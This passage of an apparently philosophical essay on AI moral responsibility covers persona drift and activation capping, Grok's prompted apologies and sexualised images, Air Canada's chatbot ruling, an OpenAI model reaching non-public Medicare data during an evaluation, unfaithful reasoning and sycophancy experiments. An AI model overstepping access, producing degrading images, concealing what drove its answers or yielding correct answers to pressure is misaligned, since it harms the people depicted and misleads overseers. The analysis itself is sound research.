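With Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 and 20 tests in each set, this comes to 4.6 / 5.37, or 0.86. A teacher can predict quite well which children will cheat most over the year, even if she can't predict whether a particular child will cheat on a given day. Doris can accept this, since most single acts are still hard to predict from a trait, and people usually blame one another for single acts.

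Averaging makes models' scores steadier as well. Contreras's scores were steady partly because each combined many answers, whereas Tosato and colleagues measured the spread of answers to single questions, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But averaging only removes noise. Contreras's thirty rounds of self-description measured precisely how models describe themselves, but those descriptions mostly failed to predict how the models behaved.

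Language models still differ from people in some ways after averaging. A person may be honest at work and dishonest at cards, but reading a paragraph about a priest won't give him a priest's moral outlook. In the study by Costa and colleagues, the models' average score for respect for authority was 2.55 without a persona, 4.58 in one persona and 1.64 in another. The same weights can run all of these personas at once for different customers. People also usually remember what they have said about themselves, and their friends hold them to it, while most models' stated intentions were no longer related to their behaviour once the conversation changed.

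Models are steadier than people in another respect. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that trained abilities fade without practice, so a dog whose master disappears may eventually stop sitting on command. A model's weights don't change from disuse, so each version keeps the same tendencies, however rarely anyone prompts them, until its developer changes or replaces it.

### Training a character

Developers now deliberately try to give their models a lasting character. According to one account, the persona selection model, a language model learns from human writing to imitate a huge range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, the assistant is the character the model has learned to play by default, but it can still play the others.

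Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long description of the character, values and behaviour it wants them to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets this out and lists several Claude models as authors. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 but had already used a version of it in training. Late in 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a description of its values that was not in its instructions, as Simon Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Askell confirmed that the description was part of the model's training.

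The constitution bases Claude's stability on its values. Claude can stay committed to what it cares about without settling what kind of thing it is, and it should resist attempts to unsettle its values through role-play or persistent pressure. When it makes a mistake, it should care about the consequences, take ownership and try to learn, but without excessive anxiety. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also says it cares about Claude's "psychological security", partly because this may affect Claude's integrity and judgment. A few limits are absolute, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

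This is close to what Hume wanted from someone who repents, but what an instance learns lasts beyond its session only if the software saves a note of it or Anthropic trains a later model on it.

Anthropic concedes in the constitution's preface that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. The evidence that such training works is encouraging but indirect. The two Claude models were by far the steadiest that Costa and colleagues tested, and the researchers suggest that the reason may be an older Anthropic method in which a model repeatedly criticises its own answers against written principles. But both models came out before Anthropic published the constitution, and the study did not compare the same model with and without the method. Claude Opus 4.6 also described its own caution inaccurately, which suggests that a model can learn to describe a character without fully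 acquiring it.

### The Assistant axis

Researchers can also look for the default persona inside a model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded each model's average activations as it played each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. They then subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. This difference gives a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the Assistant axis. A model's position along it shows how closely its current state resembles its default persona.

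Their work gives the persona selection model some support. They took two models that had not yet been through assistant training and pushed their activations along the axis. The models' descriptions of their own purpose shifted toward helpful human roles, such as therapist and consultant. The assistant therefore seems to be built partly from characters that a model learns from text before assistant training.

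To measure how far models drift from their default persona, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the persona when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A model's distance from the persona depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its distance before that message. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

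Models near the default assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers, and the rate generally rose with distance from it, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone does not make a persona harmful, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives worse answers.

Lu and colleagues therefore set a limit on how far a model can drift, a method they call activation capping:

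h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In the formula, h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, if v has length 1 and τ is 10, a position of 12 gives 12 − 10 = 2. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. A position of 7 gives 7 − 10 = −3, which is below 0, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 10.

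The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. It reduced the rate of such answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using these same prompts and tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

Capping works like Black in Frankfurt's story, who intervenes only if Jones is about to choose something Black doesn't want. Good conduct is the model's own unless the cap intervenes, in which case it is better evidence of what the engineers value than of what the model values.

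### Whether instability is permanent

The clearest evidence that training can reduce instability comes from Han and colleagues, who compared six small models before and after assistant training. Afterwards, the models' self-ratings varied 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on a questionnaire about self-control. The thirtyfold differences in moral robustness that Costa and colleagues found also suggest that instability can be reduced, since they tested only language models of broadly the same kind. Instability is therefore a matter of degree, at least in what models write on questionnaires.

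It is less clear that training can make a model's behavior match its description of itself, because assistant training made the descriptions more stable but did not make behavior match them. No developer in these studies has produced a model that keeps the same moral outlook in every role, perhaps partly because few have wanted to. Customers like models that can write a villain's dialogue or argue the other side of a case, and much of a language model's usefulness comes from its ability to imitate many characters.

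A model that gave the same cruel answer every time would have perfect moral robustness, so a steadier model isn't necessarily better. But the cruelty would be easier to attribute to the model, because nobody could dismiss the answer as a fluke. Anyone who excuses an AI agent for lacking a stable character has to show that the particular model lacks one. The moral questionnaire results suggest this would be harder to show for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Grok 4.

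## Grok's apologies and Air Canada's chatbot

Rathbun's apology, whoever wrote it, appeared on the same blog as the attack. A month earlier, news organisations had reported an apology that the chatbot Grok wrote only because a stranger asked for one. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, which replies publicly to people on his social network, X. On 28 December 2025, at a user's request, Grok posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. It was also undressing women in photographs when users asked. According to a count in The New York Times (2026), Grok produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in an earlier nine-day period.

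### Two statements within a day

One user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces the reply, which begins "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". It estimated the girls' ages at 12 to 16, attributed the incident to "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote "It's just pixels" and added that people who couldn't handle innovation should maybe log off. The two statements appeared within 24 hours, and *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* points out that a person who issued both would seem disingenuous at best.

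Many news organisations reported the remorseful version as Grok's own statement. Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologising, Reuters's began "Grok says", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* in the newsletter The Present Age. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* does mention below the headline that a user had asked for the apology.

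xAI itself had admitted nothing. It answered Reuters with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) found no official acknowledgement on the feeds of xAI or Musk. X's safety team made the first official statement on 3 January. It blamed users for their prompts and offered no apology for Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Anyone who had read only the headlines would have thought that somebody had owned up and begun repairs.

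X then limited Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked and published its findings in February, in an investigation reprinted by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told it that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27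 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time.

Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such pictures, so the fix worked there, but the chatbot would still make them when asked. The drop from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance, since there were so few requests, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything in between. The reporters were all adults, so their test doesn't show what Grok would have done with photographs of children.

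### What an apology does

The philosopher Nick Smith (not the Smith who disagrees with Shoemaker about answerability) calls the weightiest kind of apology "categorical". *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) lists its twelve features. The apologiser gets the facts right, accepts the blame and is in fact to blame. They name the real harm rather than a smaller one, identify the principle that makes it wrong, and get the apology to the victim. They are sincere, feel an appropriate emotion such as guilt, and undertake to make amends and not to reoffend. Smith intends this as an ideal, and many decent apologies fall short of it. Magnus and colleagues call the opposite extreme a rote apology, such as a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold.

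Judged only by its wording, Grok's remorseful post does better than the bank. It gives the date, describes the image and admits a breach of ethical standards. But it mentions only one image, and a few days later Wired found that Grok had posted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes. The phrase "any harm caused" leaves open whether there was any, and the post addresses the "Community" rather than the girls or their families. Its only promise of reform is made on behalf of xAI, which had made no promise itself.

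The defiant post also admits the act but rejects everything else an apology needs. From a person, it would be strong evidence of contempt. But if the first post showed that Grok was sorry, the second would show equally well that it wasn't, so neither shows much beyond what the user had asked for.

Grok did not follow every prompt, though. When dril, a well-known joker on X, told it to take back the apology and insult its critics, it answered "my apology stands", as Ars Technica also reported. This refusal is slightly better evidence of a disposition than either post, because it went against the prompt. The disposition seems to be a tendency to avoid name-calling, which was the reason Grok gave, and it had little to do with remorse.

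Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, that requires the right standing as well as the right words. It also requires beliefs about oneself. They argue that a model does not acquire such beliefs by picking up the word "I" from other people's sentences, just as someone who hears another person say "I am angry" learns that the speaker is angry, not that he is angry himself. And an apology repairs a relationship only if each side can see the other as a moral agent that can deliberately change its behaviour.

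They add that chatbots apologise to almost anyone who complains. In one of their examples, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer the other day had cost him $130. Copilot evidently knew nothing about the earlier conversation, but it said it was "really sorry" and asked what the topic had been.

The point about self-directed belief is the weakest, since children also learn "I" from other people, and Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers attribute to language models states at least somewhat like beliefs. The objection that models apologize indiscriminately is stronger, because it holds whatever a model turns out to believe. If a person apologized whenever anyone seemed displeased, people would soon stop taking the apologies seriously.

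Magnus and colleagues think users can usefully pretend that a chatbot is stating facts, but generally not that it is apologising. A friend can point out a patch of sky by telling someone to look above Orion's belt, and neither of them has to believe in the hunter. In the same way, people can treat a chatbot's sentence as testimony and then check it against the world. Pretending that it has apologised only tells them about an imaginary chatbot. Magnus and colleagues do see an exception if a chatbot apologised only when it had made a mistake, and more profusely for worse ones. Its apologies would then carry information whether or not it felt anything, as a warning light does.

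### Which failures a better set-up would fix

Suppose a clerk joins a company this morning and cannot see yesterday's files. A passer-by tells him to apologise for something the company did last week. He has no power to pay anyone, recall a product or change a rule. His apology would be about as hollow as Grok's, even though he is capable of remorse. So at least some of what was wrong with Grok's apology came from its position, and would have been wrong with an apology from anyone in that position.

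xAI could change that position. It could give Grok a searchable record of the images it had made, the power to delete them and a way to contact the people in them. Grok's account of the facts could then be accurate and complete, and an apology could reach the victims along with the news that the picture was gone. A promise not to do it again would still need somebody to change the weights or the filters, or a memory file that every later instance reads. Magnus and colleagues accept that a better chatbot could credibly signal that it will avoid an error in future.

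They also say that if a chatbot happens to do better after apologising, the improvement does not show that the apology expressed a change of heart. This is true if the improvement is a coincidence. But if writing the apology also caused the software to save a rule, and the rule then stopped the next such image, the words and the reform would be connected much as they are in a person who resolves to do better. No set-up can supply sincerity, guilt, or a commitment to the principle that the act violated. Those depend on what the system is, and on whether Keshet is right that language models cannot commit themselves to anything. A mother whose daughter's picture is circulating would probably settle for the deletion and the rule, at least from a machine, but she could reasonably want sincerity, guilt and commitment from xAI.

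### Why a model's account of itself is weak evidence

When CNBC reported "lapses in safeguards", it was repeating Grok's diagnosis of its own conduct. Grok was in a poor position to make one because, like any later instance of Rathbun, the instance that wrote the apology could only infer a cause from the text it had, which may have included other people's complaints. "A failure in safeguards" is a reasonable guess at why a chatbot might post something dreadful, but Grok could have written the same phrase if xAI had loosened the safeguards on purpose. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that something like this happened, since xAI built Grok to be less restricted than its competitors and gave it a "Spicy Mode" for suggestive content.

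Asking a chatbot to explain itself again may only produce another explanation. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model why it couldn't provide links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a site. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew both reasons, said that its training data contained no web addresses, and apologised again. The user had no better evidence for this last explanation than for the first two, although it sounds franker.

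People do this too. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by the quality of the knit or weave.

Researchers can run much better controlled versions of this experiment on language models. They plant a hint in a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the model mentions the hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models used such hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning traces. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in about 25 per cent of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

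A model might still have some access to its own workings that outsiders lack, though the survey calls the evidence mixed. When researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, the results suggested that it was using information not available from the behaviour alone. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched another model's probabilities.

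The most direct test of introspection so far is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey concludes that models can report their own states accurately but do so inconsistently, and that some apparent introspection is confabulation.

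*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is too strong. It holds that genuine introspection requires a report that depends on internal states and not just on the input, and that the model must also represent something about those states, such as that it was only guessing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. Its experiments changed the model's hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where in the text it places the change.

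*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from injecting a pain state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. But without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, however the researchers asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

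These injection experiments all test what a model can report about a state present while it answers. Grok's users were asking about a computation that another instance had finished days earlier, so even perfect introspection would not have helped. Rerunning the original context would provide far better evidence, and xAI is best placed to do that.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In the Grok case, journalists treated a chatbot as if it spoke for its maker. Two years earlier, Air Canada had tried to argue that its chatbot did not speak for the airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price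 tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the difference. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which deals with small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

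The decision concerns a small sum and does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. This hardly affects the tribunal's reasoning, which would apply equally to a printed leaflet. Even if a more capable chatbot had apologised to Moffatt, he would still have needed compensation from the airline.

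California has put a similar rule into legislation with AB 316, in force since January 2026. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution, that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. Legislators could instead make agents legal persons that pay for their own harms, but AB 316 takes the opposite approach.

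### OpenAI's answer for its agent

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He opened with "I want to begin with an apology", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports that he admitted OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to".

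Kwon offered those words, which Air Canada might have used as a defence, as part of the confession, and added, "That should not have happened." He also apologised for the conduct of the company itself, rather than of any model. OpenAI discovered the access in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. He promised that in future it would notify those affected immediately, even if it had only partial information. He said OpenAI would monitor the training of new models more closely and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

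OpenAI's apology had much of what Grok's lacked. The company had records of what its agent did, could change how it trains and tests its models, and apologized to representatives of the public it had wronged. None of this proves that Kwon was sincere. OpenAI was trying to repair relations with a government that was considering new regulation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. OpenAI also says that no personal health records were involved, but so far that claim rests largely on its own account. Still, the committee had someone to question, and it can call OpenAI back if the company doesn't keep its promises.

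### Answering for harm without fault

Kwon could hardly have claimed that OpenAI had done nothing wrong, given the delay. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must answer for harm even when they have done nothing wrong. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every care. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death was bad luck and nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, which might be only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

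Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and gives two conditions that together are enough for it. The person caused or contributed to the harm, and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, as every driver does. This differs from strict liability in law, under which someone may have to pay however careful they were. On Kiener's view, a driver who shows that he took care escapes blame, though he still had to give an answer. Shoemaker would say that the driver is not answerable, because the accident did not reflect his judgment.

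Kiener bases the view on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach and fails to, that reason survives as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them the next day or at least apologising. The driver's obligation to protect pedestrians likewise survives the accident, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. A sceptic could say that the driver owes the parents only the kindness any decent person would show them, which isn't responsibility. But kindness alone doesn't explain why the parents could reasonably expect to hear from the driver himself.

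With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, which neither decision alone would have caused. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and so must any testers, designers, regulators and executives who contributed. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates "responsibility abundance" instead of a responsibility gap.

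The obvious objection is that if forty people owe the victim an answer, she may not get a useful one from any of them. Kiener presents this as a dilemma, since nobody can practically hold all forty to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He allows that those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and should perhaps be asked first. He also suggests that someone can step forward and take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without injustice. This worked in Sydney, where Kwon volunteered an answer, but it would not have worked on xAI in early January.

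The dilemma looks less serious when there is a company to hold responsible. Moffatt did not have to find out who had written the chatbot's answers or who had failed to check them. Air Canada had sold him the tickets and controlled the website, so singling it out was not arbitrary. It could then take the matter up with its own staff or suppliers. The drawback is that a company can pay a small award without the people who made the careless decisions having to explain them.

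Kiener also has a good reply to X's attempt to blame its users. He holds that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, as with the gangster and his hired killer. The people who asked for those images did something vile, and xAI remains fully answerable for a product that generated them.

Kiener's view is less persuasive as a replacement for blame. He suggests that once people reliably answer for harm, there may be no need to blame anyone unless their answers reveal a fault. In all three cases, the answers would have revealed one. Air Canada had been careless with its chatbot, OpenAI had waited weeks to tell Australia, and Grok was still making degrading pictures in late January, after X had announced its fix.

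## Experiments in which language models are told they are wrong

Copilot apologised for a wrong answer because a user said it had given one, though it had no record of doing so. A system that accepts all criticism benefits little from it. People who take correction well change their minds when the criticism is sound and otherwise keep their view. Researchers can test whether a language model does the same by telling it that it is wrong, sometimes with good grounds and sometimes with none. The results bear on moral responsibility because, according to one influential theory, the control that responsibility requires consists largely in responding to reasons.

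### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They say an agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) gives the example of a driver who steers right, unaware that the steering is faulty and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He still guides the car, and Fischer thinks responsibility needs no more control than this, so the theory allows for responsibility whether or not determinism is true.

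A reasons-responsive mechanism must be receptive, meaning that the agent can recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require this receptivity to be regular, so the agent must be able to recognise good enough reasons to act otherwise in a range of situations that form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. He would see that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Unless he can explain this, he isn't regularly receptive and so isn't responsible for buying the ticket.

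The mechanism must also be reactive, which means that the agent can choose and act on the reasons he recognises. A man with a terror of heights may see that he should climb down a ladder from his burning flat. If nothing could get him onto the ladder, he is receptive but not reactive. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which the same mechanism is at work and he acts otherwise because he recognises a good enough reason to. They defend this weak requirement by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject this, since a man who could climb down to save his daughter might be unable to do it for his own sake. Fischer says that he could give up the claim and keep the rest of the theory.

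Finally, the mechanism must be the agent's own. The brainwashed assassin in *The Manchurian Candidate* may respond to reasons well enough to wait for a clear shot, but the reasoning isn't his. Fischer holds that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it. To do this, they must actually believe that they are agents whose actions affect the world, not merely say so.

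### Turning the theory into a test

A responsive model should change its answer when given a good objection and keep it when given an empty one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model changes 80 per cent of its answers after good objections and 60 per cent after empty ones. The difference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so most of its apparent open-mindedness is a habit of giving way. If it changed only 10 per cent after empty objections, the difference would be 0.70. The difference would be zero for a model that always or never changed its answer.

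This test is harder to pass than Fischer and Ravizza's condition of reactivity, which a model could meet by changing a single answer for a good reason. It is closer to their requirement that an agent show an understandable pattern. They define that pattern by the real reasons an agent recognises and do not directly address false alarms. But a man who put his concert ticket back whenever a stranger frowned at him would be about as puzzling as the one who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million.

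The theory is difficult to apply to a language model because Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons, but a model receives everything as text in its context. A customer's objection gives it a new reason, while a personality file like Rathbun's seems to change the mechanism, and the boundary between the two kinds of change is unclear. Most experiments avoid this problem by adding only one short message. They also don't test ownership, since a model can write "that was my mistake" without having any beliefs about its own agency.

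*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts challenges into six types, drawn from research on human conversation. It distinguishes, for example, a factual correction from a challenge to the model's right to give advice at all. A challenge to that right provides no evidence against the advice, but it may be an excellent reason to stop giving it.

### Pressure against evidence

The closest match to this test is an experiment by Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They asked four small open models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, arithmetic reasoning and fact-checking. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with relevant evidence. The table shows averages over the four question sets, and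 the last column applies the subtraction above.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 0.366 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −0.098 |

Both Llama models dropped right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. The difference between the two rates is a rough measure, because the rates come from different questions, and the questions a model first gets wrong may be harder for it to get right later. The pressure also gave the models a little reason to change their answers, since a user who proposes an answer might know something, but hardly enough to justify a model dropping seven right answers in ten.

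All four models corrected fewer mistakes when the same note began with "I think", which made it read as the user's own opinion. Qwen's correction rate fell from 53.7 to 40.0 per cent. Some caution about a user's opinion is reasonable, but these models gave considerable weight to a user's unsupported assertion, yet gave less weight to evidence when it seemed to come from the user.

Ma and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by fine-tuning the models on pairs of better and worse replies, which taught them to keep a right answer under pressure, to accept good evidence, or to do both. On the fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure cut its yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut its corrections after evidence by about 50 points. On the arithmetic questions, training it to accept evidence raised its corrections by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7. Training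 the models to do both helped, but the problem remained on one to three of the four sets of questions, depending on the model.

Part of the explanation seems to lie inside the models. Ma and colleagues found that the components behind yielding overlapped substantially with those behind learning from evidence. Making a model less likely to yield may therefore also make it ignore good criticism. However, on questions about obscure people and things, the joint training reduced Llama-3.1's yielding by 46.9 points and also raised its rate of correction.

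In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that the models of the time rarely improved their reasoning when asked to think again without new information. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Flips?* that later researchers had more success by adding ways for a model to verify its answers. But *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, challenges that offer no new information lead models to abandon correct answers, while neither challenging a model nor simply asking again corrects wrong ones.

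### Stubborn and easily swayed

Models can also be too attached to their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London (2025) tested for both faults in one experiment. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 per cent, and could change its answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no opinion. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

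Gemma changed its first answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it was shown that answer and 32.5 per cent when the answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed with the answer, these rates rose to 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. Showing Gemma its own answer made it more confident, although this gave it no new information about the city in the question. When the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, Gemma usually changed it, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown.

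To find out how far the advice should have moved it, the researchers compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' theorem. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other answer, its new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose a model's confidence in its first answer, p, is 0.8, and an adviser whose accuracy, a, is 0.7 disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as the ideal reasoner, on average. In this example, its confidence would fall by about 0.43 instead of 0.17, to 0.37, and it would reverse its answer. Gemma gave agreement close to the right weight.

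The clearest failure involved an adviser that was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. The ideal reasoner ignores such advice, but when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above about 0.77.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma changed its answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, and less often when its initial confidence was higher. So it responded to real reasons, but by the wrong amount. People often do this too, and they are not excused for it under the theory of guidance control. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models of the time, also stuck to answers they could see.

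One remedy, described in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), is to have the agent record its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The agent can then compare an objection with the evidence it already had. This method requires no retraining.

### When the objection is a bad argument

An argument for a wrong answer is harder to resist than a bare "Are you sure?", and it tests a model's judgement more than its ability to withstand pressure. Nikeghbal and colleagues told seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a new session, each model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read one of the arguments and answered again. The researchers left out any sign of an annoyed or insistent user.

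Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 per cent. Larger Qwen models abandoned correct answers less often than smaller ones, but size wasn't decisive, because Llama 3.3 70B did so about twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B. Extended reasoning might have helped the models find the flaws, but the researchers had switched it off.

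A student who changes a right answer after hearing a clever argument against it is at least responding to something that looks like a reason, so giving way to a plausible argument is not always a failure of receptivity. The study has no human results for comparison. It also has no matching set of good arguments, so it can't show whether models respond differently to good and bad objections. But Llama 3.1 8B gave way almost every time, as readily to one-sentence arguments as to ten-sentence ones, so it can hardly have been weighing them.

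In another condition, the researchers told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven then changed more answers. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4 to 30.4 per cent, and the small Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 64.3 to 83.0. The models gave extra weight to what they were told was their own work, as Gemma did when its first answer was visible. This is far from ownership in Fischer's sense, since a model that took responsibility for its reasoning would, if anything, check it.

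Averages also hide large differences between kinds of question. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B abandoned 3.9 per cent of its right answers on arithmetic questions and 35.9 per cent on fact-checking. This matters for blame because of Todd and Tognazzini's main objection to the theory of guidance control. They imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse his friends. Tony sees other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot see this victim's pain that way. His mechanism is receptive enough in general, and it reacts to the reasons he does see, so he is responsible under the theory even though he couldn't have recognised the reason not to slap this victim.

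Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against what it did. A benchmark score would not be enough to show that an AI agent meets this requirement, because a model could respond very well to objections about arithmetic and still be unable to recognise the one reason that should have stopped it from lying to Al. An investigator would have to go back to that case and test whether the model could recognise that reason there.

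### Arguments about right and wrong

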